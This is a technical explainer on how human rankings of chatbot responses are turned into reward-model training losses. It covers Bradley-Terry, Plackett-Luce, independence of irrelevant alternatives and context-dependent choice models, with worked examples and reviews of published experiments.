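# Do later picks depend on earlier ones? Context-dependent choice models and human rankings for reward modelling

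## Rankings, choices and reward models

A reward model is trained on human judgements to give a single score to each of a language model's responses to a prompt. Developers use these scores late in a chatbot's training to encourage good answers, because they have no formula for what makes an answer good. The judgements usually come from paid annotators, who either pick the better of two responses to the same prompt or rank several.

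The standard statistical approach treats such an order as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. This is convenient because it turns one ranking into several pieces of evidence. It also relies on an assumption about how people choose, and choice theorists have found violations of that assumption in data from ballots, food surveys and school applications.

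### What a reward model is for

Most later work follows the template of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its three steps. First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned its language model GPT-3 on them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt in a second set of about 33,000, and OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings. Finally, the language model generated new responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. The reward model provides the scores because this step requires far more judgements than 40 people could supply.

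The reward model is a language model with a different last layer. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, rather than a probability for every possible next word.

Developers could ask annotators for that number directly. They mostly don't, because relative judgements are easier to obtain than calibrated scores, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*. One person's seven out of ten is another's five. But comparisons are not scores, so training needs a rule that links the two, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A, and w(A) for its weight, which is the exponential of the score. Then

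P(A beats B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

If A has weight 4 and B has weight 3, annotators should prefer A in four cases out of seven, or about 57%. This probability depends only on the difference r(A) − r(B), so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it, and a reward of 2.3 is meaningful only when compared with another reward for the same prompt.

Training uses the rule to fit scores to observed choices. Lambert derives the loss in *Lecture 2* of a course on learning from human feedback. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If the annotator prefers A, the penalty is −ln(4/7), about 0.56. If the annotator prefers B, it is −ln(3/7), about 0.85, and the training step raises B's score and lowers A's. The size of the change is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the option the annotator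 rejected, so unlikely choices move the scores more than likely ones.

Most current training data has this paired form. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert says that almost everyone reduces annotators' judgements to one chosen and one rejected response. *RightDiff* (2026), for example, draws on a pool of about 109,000 pairs, some from professional annotators. Full rankings are still used, as in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), which fits its reward model directly to them.

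### Utility plus noise

The usual justification for assuming that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula is a random utility model. Each item has a fixed value, each judgement adds random noise to it, and the person chooses the item with the highest sum. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed the idea in 1927 with normal (bell-shaped) noise. For an annotator, the noise might come from a skimmed paragraph, a passing mood, or a fact that happened to come to mind.

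The shape of the noise determines the formula. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) gives a proof, originally by Holman and Marley, that if every item gets independent Gumbel noise of the same spread, the chance of choosing an item from any set is its weight divided by the total weight of the set. The Gumbel, or double exponential, distribution is a lopsided bell with a longer tail on the high side. Economists call this rule for choice probabilities the multinomial logit, and machine-learning researchers call it the softmax. Bradley-Terry is the special case where the set has two items.

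Under the softmax rule, the odds between two items stay the same whatever the other options are. If four responses A, B, C and D have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, an annotator choosing the best of all four picks B with probability 3/10 and C with probability 2/10. Removing A raises these probabilities to 3/6 and 2/6, but the odds of B over C remain 3 to 2. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and Duncan Luce made it the basis of a theory of choice in 1959.

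In the standard counterexample to independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), a commuter takes a car and a red bus equally often. Then a blue bus becomes available, identical to the red one except for its color. IIA keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at one to one, and the two buses are equally attractive, so each option must get a third of the trips. A real commuter would presumably still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses.

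Two samples from one language model are often near-copies, like the red and blue buses. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for the effect in 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. They tested a consequence of giving each model a single score, because votes on pairs cannot be used to test IIA itself. If A's odds against B are 4 to 3 and B's against C are 3 to 2, A's against C must be 2 to 1. This rule failed for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

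The same researchers tested IIA itself by showing four language-model judges menus of three answers. Swapping an unrelated answer for a near-copy of one option drew votes mostly from that option, shifting the log-odds by 0.10 (enough to turn an even chance into 52.5%). Within single prompts, where a reward model makes its comparisons, the average shift was only 0.03, and the interval included zero. In a data set where 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen, the shift was clear for just one pair of related models. So IIA fails for machine-written text, but there is still little evidence that it fails when a person compares several responses to one prompt.

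### A ranking as repeated selection

The softmax rule covers a single choice. To get from there to a ranking, suppose that the annotator picks the best response, sets it aside, picks the best of what is left, and carries on until one remains. Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander (2023), in *Learning Rich Rankings*, call this repeated selection. A pick is one step of the process, and the remaining set is whatever the annotator has not yet ranked. If every pick follows the softmax rule with the same scores, the result is the Plackett-Luce model. For K responses in the order 1, 2, …, K, its formula is

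P(ranking) = [w(1) / (w(1) + … + w(K))] × [w(2) / (w(2) + … + w(K))] × … × [w(K−1) / (w(K−1) + w(K))]

This formula relies on IIA. Each pick shrinks the set of remaining responses, so a single list of scores can describe the whole ranking only if the odds of picking one remaining response over another stay the same as others are removed.

Here is the calculation for an annotator who ranks the four responses A, B, C, D, in that order.

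| Pick | Remaining set | Total weight | Response picked | Probability | Penalty (−ln) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 10 | A | 4/10 | 0.92 |
| 2 | B, C, D | 6 | B | 3/6 | 0.69 |
| 3 | C, D | 3 | C | 2/3 | 0.41 |
| – | D | 1 | D | 1 | 0 |

The probabilities multiply to 2/15, about 13%, and the penalties add up to 2.01, which is the training loss for this ranking. This is the most likely order, but an annotator who fits the model perfectly will produce it only twice in fifteen attempts on average. The reverse order, D, C, B, A, has a probability of 1/10 × 2/9 × 3/7, or 1/105.

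With two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, as the appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) points out. With more, a developer can train on the whole ranking or break it into all the pairs it implies and train on those (the all-pairs loss). *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes the all-pairs approach as keeping the data but discarding the joint structure of the ranking.

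### Three senses in which later picks depend on earlier ones

People who ask whether the picks in a ranking are independent can mean quite different things.

Later picks depend on earlier ones because each pick removes a response from the set. If A goes first, B has a 3/6 chance of going second. If D goes first, B's chance is 3/9, because A is still in the set. Every ranking has this dependence, and it is harmless because the formula uses only the responses that remain at each pick. Seshadri and Ugander claim that picks are independent of one another only once the remaining sets are known.

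**The earlier pick is evidence about who is choosing.** Suppose that a prompt has two short responses and two long ones. Half the annotators prefer brevity, and for them each short response has weight 4 and each long one weight 1. The other half have the opposite weights. If an annotator picks a short response first, the probability that they prefer brevity is 80%, so the other short response comes second with probability 0.8 × 4/6 + 0.2 × 1/9, or 56%. If everyone thought all four responses were equally good, the figure would be 33%. Each annotator follows Plackett-Luce exactly, with fixed weights, and the dependence appears only when their rankings are pooled. Lasting differences of this kind are called annotator heterogeneity, and *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) models them in the same way, as a mixture of Plackett-Luce types, each with its own reward function.

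An earlier pick can change how an annotator values the remaining responses. After the annotator ranks a thorough, well-sourced response first, the next one may look careless, even though it would have looked fine by itself. An annotator who has already rewarded one long answer may find a second one redundant. In both cases, the weights of the remaining responses change. This is a context effect, a change in how someone values one item caused by the other items shown or already picked. Context-dependent models add terms to the scores to capture it.

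Plackett-Luce with a single list of scores allows the removal of the picked response and rules out the other two. Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen (2020), in *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking*, formalize this exclusion with an axiom called Independence from the Past. Under this axiom, if the items are split into a top group and a bottom group, learning that the top group came out on top, and in what order, must reveal nothing about the order of the bottom group. In the worked example, C beats D two-thirds of the time, whether A and B came first (in either order) or the annotator never saw them. Bamber and colleagues show that any distribution of rankings with this property is a Plackett-Luce distribution.

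Heterogeneity and context effects are easy to confuse. A jump from 33% to 56% could come from two camps of annotators with steady tastes, or from a single camp whose taste for brevity grows once they have rewarded it. The first case requires separating the annotators, while the second requires changing the choice model. Pooled pairs don't help distinguish the two cases. In the example of the two camps, all six pairs come out at exactly 50:50, as they would if nobody had any preference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise preferences cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. That is a good reason to collect rankings, though a ranking of three does not by itself distinguish heterogeneity from context effects.

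### Sorting once instead of picking repeatedly

An annotator might read all four responses, form an overall impression of each, and rank them by those impressions instead of picking one response at a time. A random utility model represents this as drawing noise once for each response and sorting the responses by utility plus noise, whereas repeated selection draws new noise at each pick. With Gumbel noise, the two procedures still give exactly the same ranking probabilities, those of Plackett-Luce.

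The reason is easiest to see if each response is treated as an alarm clock. Yellott's proof turns each noisy utility into a random waiting time, with the highest utility becoming the shortest wait. The waiting times follow the exponential distribution, and the response weights are the rates, so A's clock rings at rate 4, B's at 3, C's at 2 and D's at 1. A rings first with probability 4/10. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so the time B, C and D have already waited doesn't affect how much longer they will take. After A rings, the other three behave as if they had just been started, and B rings next with probability 3/6. *Leveraging Recursive Gumbel-Max Trick for Approximate Inference in Combinatorial Spaces* (2021) builds its algorithms on this property. Programmers also rely on it to generate random Plackett-Luce rankings. *PLR* (2026), for example, adds Gumbel noise once and sorts,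 instead of making a slow sequence of separate picks.

Ragain and Ugander (2019) note in *Choosing to Rank* that sorting once and picking repeatedly lead to different rankings in random utility models without Gumbel noise, including Thurstone's model with normal noise. A developer can't tell from pairs alone whether the noise is Gumbel. Yellott shows that several noise distributions give the Bradley-Terry formula for sets of two, but that sets of three rule out all of them except Gumbel. The normal model's predictions for pairs are also almost identical to Bradley-Terry's.

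A good fit to Plackett-Luce therefore does not establish whether annotators picked responses in sequence or sorted them. It can matter, however, whether they work from the best response down or from the worst up. An annotator with fixed impressions gets the same order either way. But if an annotator judges afresh at each step and removes the worst response first, using a softmax rule with the weights inverted, D comes last 48% of the time in the worked example, compared with 55% under Plackett-Luce.

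### The top and the bottom of a ranking

Plackett-Luce assumes that the scores and the amount of noise stay the same from the first pick to the last. Seshadri and Ugander's comparisons give some reason to doubt this assumption. On ranked ballots, sushi preferences, car races and search results, their context-dependent model predicted first place about as well as Plackett-Luce did, but predicted the places just below first much better. None of these rankings came from annotators judging text.

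The reliability of later picks matters more in longer rankings, because a larger share of the pairs depends on those picks. A ranking of nine responses, the longest that OpenAI's contractors produced, contains eight picks and implies 36 pairs, 28 of which leave out the top response. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. That average could mean 73% agreement on every pair, or 90% on the eight pairs that include the top response and 68% on the rest. A developer who trains on the whole ranking is assuming something close to the first case, in which the lower part of the ranking is about as reliable as the top.

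## Collecting ranked feedback and turning it into a training loss

A ranking of four responses can be used in training as six comparisons, three successive picks, a single pick or a single comparison. These options differ in how much they use the lower part of the ranking. If all annotators follow the same Plackett-Luce model, three of the four options produce the same scores with enough data. But if annotators' tastes vary, the resulting reward models can differ in which response they score higher.

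### Who does the ranking

Some early work collected only the first pick. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to choose the best of four continuations of a text, and trained a reward model on those choices. Ordinary use also produces this kind of feedback. In an example from *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a language model suggests several replies to someone helping a customer, who sends one of them or writes another without ranking the rest.

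For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked its contractors for full rankings because this was a faster way to collect comparisons. Each ranking gave six to 36 pairs, so the 33,000 training prompts produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. When contractors evaluated the finished models, they also rated the quality of each response from 1 to 7, but the reward model's loss uses only comparisons.

Two features of this protocol limit what we can learn from the rankings about dependence between picks. Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors partly by how well their rankings agreed with the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. This probably excluded some people with unusual tastes, making the annotators less heterogeneous than a wider group would be. Most of the responses also came from OpenAI's own fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, so contractors may often have had to rank nearly identical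 responses. The instructions for the final evaluations told contractors to mark some close cases as ties, which the Plackett-Luce formula does not allow.

In some newer work, a model does the ranking. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, generated five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts and ranked them with an existing reward model. That model scores each response separately and the ranking sorts those scores, so no pick can depend on an earlier one. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, a 2026 study of robot training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked three to five images of a robot arm by how far the task had progressed. It saw all the images together, so context could have affected its rankings, but any such effects would come from the model rather than a person.

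### Four losses from one ranking

In the table below, the responses are numbered by the annotator's ranking, from 1 (best) to K (worst), and w is the weight of a response, as before. The last column shows the penalty for the order A, B, C, D when the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1.

| Loss | Penalty for one ranking | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | average of −ln[w(i) / (w(i) + w(j))] over every pair with i ranked above j | 0.40 |
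| Plackett-Luce | sum of −ln[w(i) / (w(i) + … + w(K))] for i = 1 to K−1 | 2.01 |
| Top pick only | −ln[w(1) / (w(1) + … + w(K))] | 0.92 |
| Best against worst | −ln[w(1) / (w(1) + w(K))] | 0.22 |

The sizes of these penalties are not comparable, because each loss counts a different number of events. The important difference between the losses is how they treat the picks after the first.

The top-pick loss ignores every pick after the first, so careless or context-dependent choices lower in the ranking can't distort it. It still assumes that the softmax rule holds for a choice from the full set, including any near-copies. The Plackett-Luce loss uses the same first pick and adds the later ones, treating each as a fresh choice made with the same scores and as reliably as the first.

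The all-pairs loss requires that people prefer the higher response in each pair with the Bradley-Terry probability, no matter what else was on the screen or how late in the ranking they separated the two. It also treats the pairs as independent judgements, but an annotator who puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. Multiplying the six pair probabilities in the example gives the order A, B, C, D a probability of about 9%, compared with 13% under Plackett-Luce.

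Pairing the best response with the worst relies on last place as much as on first and discards everything ranked between them. Tang and Feng cite several academic studies that score multiple responses with a reward model and keep only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones.

Because the pairs overlap, OpenAI's reward model overfitted when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them all into one data set. After a single pass through the data, the model fitted its training examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones. Each response in a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs, so one pass could use the same response for eight separate updates. The researchers instead kept all the pairs from one prompt in a single batch element, so that they contributed to the same update. This stopped the overfitting and reduced computation, because the network processed each response only once. A ranking of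 nine needed nine forward passes instead of 36.

They also divided the loss by the number of pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that prompts with more responses would otherwise contribute more to the total because they generate more pairs. A ranking of nine responses would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

### What the theory guarantees if Plackett-Luce holds

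Treating overlapping pairs as separate comparisons does not bias the scores if people rank according to Plackett-Luce and the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that under these conditions both the all-pairs loss and the Plackett-Luce loss are consistent, which means that their estimates approach the true reward as the number of rankings grows.

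In the alarm-clock example from the previous section, whether A's clock rings before D's depends only on their own rates, 4 and 1. So A finishes above D in four-fifths of full rankings, as Bradley-Terry predicts for the two alone. The same is true of every pair, so the correct scores fit all of them at once. Because the six pairs overlap, they carry less information than six separate comparisons would, but the overlap doesn't bias the estimates.

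For the all-pairs loss, the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most about

C × √[(d + ln(1/δ)) / n]

where n is the number of rankings, d is the number of features and C is a constant that depends on the range of possible rewards. Four times as many rankings halve the bound. The corresponding bound for the Plackett-Luce loss is larger by a factor of K², or 81 for rankings of nine, which would seem to favor all pairs. Zhu and colleagues put this down to a loose step in their proof. When they compare the spread of the two estimates in very large samples, Plackett-Luce comes out ahead. It is the maximum-likelihood method, so it uses the actual probability of the whole ranking, whereas the all-pairs loss replaces that probability with a product of pair probabilities.

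Their simulations, which used three features and between 10 and 500 simulated rankings, are consistent with this. Both errors shrank as the data grew, and the Plackett-Luce error was smaller, with a greater advantage for rankings of nine items than for rankings of four. However, the simulated annotators followed Plackett-Luce perfectly, and the features stayed fixed, whereas training a real reward model changes the features too.

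An accurate reward estimate also doesn't guarantee good behavior from the language model trained on it, because the bound measures error only on the kinds of difference between responses that appear in the data. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which always giving the one with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however much data there is. This happens because responses that annotators rarely compared can get scores that are far too high by chance. Lowering the scores of such responses solves the problem in their example, but collecting longer rankings of the kinds of response that annotators already compare often would not.

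Rank-breaking means splitting a ranking into pairs and fitting Bradley-Terry to them. Which pairs the developer keeps matters, even if Plackett-Luce is exactly right. Zhu and colleagues showed that keeping all of them is safe. Keeping only the pairs that compare the first pick with each rejected response is also safe. In the worked example, A comes first with probability 4/10 and D with probability 1/10, so the odds between them are still 4 to 1.

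Keeping only the best and worst responses from each ranking can make the gap between them look much larger than it is. A comes first and D last in about 23% of rankings, and the reverse happens in about 2%. Among these rankings, the odds that A beats D are therefore 11.3 to 1, although the true odds are 4 to 1. The order is right, but the odds are too high because an annotator who happens to put the weaker response first is unlikely to also put the stronger one last.

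The theory does not determine which loss works better in practice. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* summarizes results from Lee, Yi and Oh, who proved that longer rankings can make learning more efficient under Plackett-Luce if the developer chooses informative items to rank. They also found that rank-breaking ran faster and performed better than the Plackett-Luce loss on the same rankings.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* also compares the two losses directly. A robot arm learned three simulated tasks (opening a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button) from reward models trained on GPT-5.6 Luna's rankings. For each task and ranking length, one set of runs used the Plackett-Luce loss and the other used all pairs. Plackett-Luce had the higher average success rate in only three of the nine comparisons. The largest gap, 26% against 7% on the button task with five images, favored Plackett-Luce but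 was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.405). With five runs per condition and standard errors as large as 22 percentage points, the study could have detected only very large differences. Its results give no reason to expect the efficiency advantage proved by Zhu and colleagues to appear in a trained system.

### When annotators want different things

All these guarantees apply to annotators who share the same underlying scores. Xu and colleagues tested what happens to the top-pick loss when annotators have different tastes. They collected 200 answers to the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" from each of two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 tended to answer in one short sentence, while GPT-4 added some background.

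The researchers used GPT-4 instead of human annotators, instructing it to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and to try to learn more about the question the other 70%. They built two training sets of 800 choices each. Each choice in the first set was between one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer, while each choice in the second was between one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. They then trained a reward model on each set, starting from a small version of Google's PaLM 2, and tested both models on 1,000 new pairs.

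The reward model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of the test choices, roughly the most that any model that gives each answer a single score could achieve with these annotators. The model trained on sets of four predicted less than 50%, worse than guessing, and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher.

The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both conditions. Under IIA, that share should have risen. If one detailed answer beats the brief one by 7 to 3, three of them together should beat it by 21 to 3, or 87.5% of the time. Because the share stayed near 70%, the reward model could fit the choices only by giving each detailed answer a lower score, even though the annotators' preferences had not changed.

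All four losses can be compared in a simplified version of the experiment. Suppose a prompt has three detailed responses and one brief one. The 70% of annotators who like detail rank the brief response last, and the 30% who like brevity rank it first. Both groups are indifferent among the detailed responses and order them randomly. Each detailed response has a weight of 1, and the brief one has a weight of b. In a pairwise comparison, 70% of annotators would choose a detailed response over the brief one, so b should be less than 1, and its Bradley-Terry value is 3/7, or 0.43.

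When annotators record only their top pick, they choose the brief response over its three rivals 30% of the time. If each rival has weight 1, the brief response's fitted weight b solves b / (b + 3) = 0.3, which gives b = 1.29. The reward model therefore scores the brief response above each rival, even though most annotators like it less.

When all pairs are used, the brief response ranks above any particular detailed one in 30% of rankings, so b / (b + 1) = 0.3 and b = 0.43, which is the correct value. Comparing the best response with the worst gives the same value, because the brief response is always at one end of the ranking and a detailed one is at the other.

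The calculation for full rankings under Plackett-Luce takes one more step. The best-fitting b makes the number of picks that the brief response should win, according to the model, equal to the number it actually wins, which is 0.3 per ranking. It is available for the first pick in every ranking, and for the second and third in the 70% where it has not already won. So

0.3 = b / (b + 3) + 0.7 × [b / (b + 2) + b / (b + 1)]

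and b is about 0.26. The order is right, but the gap is too large. In a straight comparison, this reward model would predict that 80% of annotators choose the detailed response, when only 70% do. An annotator who likes detail passes over the brief response three times, and the Plackett-Luce loss counts these as three pieces of evidence, although one taste explains them all.

Of the four losses, only the top-pick loss gets the order wrong, and it is the only one that ignores the picks below first place. The first picks show that the three detailed responses shared 70% of the votes. Only the lower picks show that everyone who voted for one detailed response also preferred the other two to the brief one, so a developer who discards the lower picks for being noisy can lose this information.

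Xu and colleagues suggest that turning each choice into several pairwise choices might give more robust results, though they didn't test this. In the simplified case, this conversion would change nothing if annotators gave only a first pick. The brief response would beat three rivals in 30% of cases and lose to one in 70%, which makes 0.9 wins for every 0.7 losses and again gives a weight of 1.29. To fix the problem, the conversion also needs a ranking of the responses the annotator did not choose.

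The number of detailed responses also matters. With two instead of three, the weight from top picks would be 0.86 and the order would be correct. Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for annotators who are indifferent between responses of the same kind. With enough data, a language model trained on the resulting rewards will produce only the less popular kind if the more popular kind's share of the responses, in sets that contain both kinds, is larger than its supporters' share of the annotators.

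In the simulation, 60% of annotators preferred the first kind of response, and the original language model produced that kind 80% of the time. Training on pairs worked because a mixed pair always contains one response of each kind. In mixed sets of four, the first kind made up 66% of the responses on average, more than the 60% of annotators who preferred it, and training failed. Improving the language model can make this worse, because a better model fills each set with more of the responses that most people like, which divides those people's votes among more responses.

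It is unclear how often this happens with human annotators. People who like detailed answers usually prefer some of them to others, which weakens the effect. Bakshi and colleagues looked for vote-splitting between near-copies within single prompts and found only a slight shift among language-model judges. Still, the error comes from the mixture of tastes and the make-up of the sets, so collecting more first picks of the same kind would not remove it.

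### Ranked Choice Preference Optimization

Tang and Feng's method, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization, lets a developer replace the Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce formula with another choice model. It builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The reward of a response is a multiple of the logarithm of a ratio: the language model's current probability of producing the response divided by its probability when training began. The developer can then build a training loss from any formula that converts rewards into the probability of a choice or ranking.

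They try two losses. The first is the Plackett-Luce loss, stopped after the first k picks. With k = 1, it is the top-pick loss. The second uses only the order of the rewards. The chance of choosing a response is proportional to φ raised to the number of responses in the set with higher rewards, where φ is between 0 and 1. With φ = 1/2 and four responses, the chances are 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15. With the same φ and only two responses, the one with the higher reward is chosen two times in three, whether its reward is slightly higher or much higher.

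For five responses ranked down to second place, the penalty under this rank-based model is

ln(1/φ) × [4 × s(r₂ − r₁) + s(r₃ − r₂) + s(r₄ − r₂) + s(r₅ − r₂)]

where r₁ is the reward of the first pick, r₂ that of the second, r₃ to r₅ are those of the other three in any order, and s(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth step from 0 to 1. The factor of 4 puts most of the emphasis on the order of the top two. Since s never exceeds 1, one badly mistaken comparison can add only a limited amount to the penalty. Under Bradley-Terry there is no such limit. Tang and Feng suggest that the reliance on order makes the model robust to noisy feedback, which may explain its good results.

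The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, trained with each loss and tested on two sets of prompts. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and also reports a win rate adjusted for the length of the answers. Arena-Hard compares answers to 500 technical problems with those of an older version of GPT-4. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, picked the winner of each comparison.

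| Loss | Data from each ranking of five | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | Adjusted for length (%) | Arena-Hard win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | best against worst | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 |
| DPO | all pairs implied by the top two places | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| Plackett-Luce | top pick | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 |
| Plackett-Luce | top two picks | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 |
| Rank-based | best against worst | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
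| Rank-based | top pick | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 |
| Rank-based | top two picks | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 |

The best version beat ordinary DPO by almost 13 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2. The 19.5-point lead that Tang and Feng highlight is over IPO, another pairwise method, because they count DPO as a special case of their own framework. About two-thirds of the 13 points came from replacing the formula while still training on only the same best and worst responses. Adding a second pick to the Plackett-Luce loss made no clear difference to any of the three scores.

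Most of the advantage also disappeared after the adjustment for length, which suggests the new losses encouraged longer answers. On the adjusted measure, the best version led DPO by less than one point, and SimPO, an existing pairwise method, beat both with 44.2%. When GPT-5-mini judged the Arena-Hard answers instead, DPO scored 25.9% and the top-two version 25.8%.

All pairs gave the worst result in the table, although in the 70/30 example it was the only loss that recovered the correct weight from full rankings without discarding any. The two findings don't conflict, because a single reward model produced Tang and Feng's rankings, so there were no differences of taste for the extra pairs to capture. Training on all pairs took 11.5 hours, compared with 1.5 for DPO on one pair per prompt, which suggests that the network processed each pair separately. If so, it may have overfitted in the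 way that OpenAI avoided by keeping each prompt's pairs together.

Tang and Feng also varied the number of picks. With one, two, three and all four picks from each set of five, the rank-based loss gave AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 51.2%, 53.0%, 52.6% and 51.1%. They suggest that lower places are harder to tell apart and add noise, or that ranking them burdens the annotators. But the differences are close to the standard error of 1.7 points and no annotators were involved, so the experiment can't show at what depth a person's ranking stops being useful.

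The framework is more flexible than Plackett-Luce because it allows violations of IIA. Under the rank-based model with φ = 1/2, the odds of choosing the best response over the third-best are 4 to 1 when the second-best is present and 2 to 1 when it is absent. But Tang and Feng assume that the responses in a set affect a choice only through their rewards, so both of their models treat any two sets with the same rewards alike. In the commuter's case, a second bus identical to the first would take the same share of trips from the car as an equally attractive train would. The models also cannot represent a response losing value after the annotator picks another that makes the same point. To represent that, a model needs terms that depend on which other responses are in the set or which ones the annotator has already picked.

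## Models in which earlier picks change later ones

The simplest terms of this kind let each item in a set raise or lower the score of each other item by an amount fixed for that pair. Suppose items a, b and c have base scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0, and the only effects are that c lowers a's score by 0.6 and raises b's by 0.2. With all three available, they score 0.4, 1.0 and 0, so the softmax rule gives b 52% of first picks, a 29% and c 19%. If someone picks c first, the scores of a and b return to 1.0 and 0.8, and a has a 55% chance of being picked next. Under Plackett-Luce, removing c never changes which of a and b is more likely to be picked.

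If the items were responses, response c might be a fuller version of response a, making a look incomplete while both are on the screen. Response b might take a different approach and look slightly better by contrast. After the annotator has ranked c and set it aside, response a no longer looks worse by comparison with it.

The example is a small case of the context-dependent model (CDM), which *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) proposed for single choices. Later work applied it to whole rankings.

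### Building the model term by term

Seshadri and colleagues start from the universal logit, a model with no restrictions, in which every item has a separate score in every set that contains it. They then split each of these scores into parts:

score of x in S = r(x) + Σ u(x, z) + Σ u(x, {y, z}) + …

Here r(x) is the base score of item x. The first sum has one term for each other item z in the set S, the next has one for each pair of other items, and so on. Batsell and Polking used a similar expansion in 1985 to model the market shares of competing products.

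Keeping only r(x) gives the softmax rule, with independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The CDM also keeps the terms for single items:

P(x from S) = exp[r(x) + Σ u(x, z)] / (the sum of the same expression over every item in S)

The terms need not be symmetrical. For example, a thorough response can make a short one look careless even if the short one doesn't change how the thorough one looks.

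Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeepHalo* how the expansion represents several well-known context effects. In the decoy effect, z is a clearly worse version of x and makes x more attractive, so u(x, z) is positive. In the similarity effect, z is a near-copy of x and makes x less attractive, so u(x, z) is negative. In the compromise effect, a middling option becomes more attractive when there is an extreme option on either side of it. Zhang and colleagues represent this with a term for the two extremes together. The CDM leaves out that term but can still produce the effect. Seshadri and colleagues point out that the effect is a preference reversal, in which one item leads in a pair and the other leads once a third is added. Terms for single items are enough to produce such a reversal, as in the a, b, c example.

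The published formula for the CDM has no separate base scores because Seshadri and colleagues fold them into the context terms. Subtracting r(z) from every u(x, z) lowers each item's score by the total of the other items' base scores, which produces the same differences between items as adding each item's own base score. For n items, this leaves a table of n(n − 1) numbers, one of which is redundant because adding a constant to the whole table doesn't change the choice probabilities.

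The table below compares the number of free parameters in three models of the picks in a ranking. The last column shows how many are needed to describe any distribution of rankings.

| Items | Plackett-Luce | CDM | Universal logit | Any distribution of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 11 | 17 | 23 |
| 9 | 8 | 71 | 1,793 | 362,879 |

With three items, the CDM can reproduce any distribution of rankings in which every order has a nonzero probability. That includes distributions produced by two groups of annotators with stable preferences, so a good fit to rankings of three responses is not evidence of context effects. With four or more items, there are some distributions the model cannot reproduce.

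The six numbers that make up the gap between 17 and 23 at four items describe how the choice between the last two items depends on the order of the first two. Neither the universal logit nor the CDM can use that order, because their scores depend only on which items remain. Both models give the same probabilities for the third pick whether an annotator ranked a first and b second or b first and a second. The CDM therefore cannot represent cases where a response suffers mainly from comparison with the one ranked just before it.

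The CDM's full name, context dependent random utility model, is misleading. In a random utility model, b is picked from a, b and c only when its value plus noise is higher than both a's and c's, so it would also have been picked over a alone. Adding an item can therefore never raise the probability of picking another. In the example, adding c raises b's share from 45% to 52%, so the CDM is not a random utility model, as Ragain and Ugander state. It becomes one in special cases such as Plackett-Luce, where all the context terms are zero.

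Much larger reversals are possible. Seshadri and colleagues construct a case in which people choose item *a* 80% of the time from a set of three, but only 11% of the time when it is paired with either of the other two. The CDM fits these figures exactly.

### The low-rank form

A full table of context terms grows with the square of the number of items. To shrink it, Seshadri and colleagues give each item two short lists of q numbers. The target list t(x) describes how x responds to other items, and the context list h(x) describes how x affects them. The context term is then the sum of their products:

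u(x, z) = t₁(x) × h₁(z) + … + t_q(x) × h_q(z)

One number per list is enough for the a, b, c example if the base scores stay separate. The context numbers can be h(c) = 1 and h(a) = h(b) = 0, with t(a) = −0.6 and t(b) = 0.2. For n items, the lists contain 2nq numbers in total.

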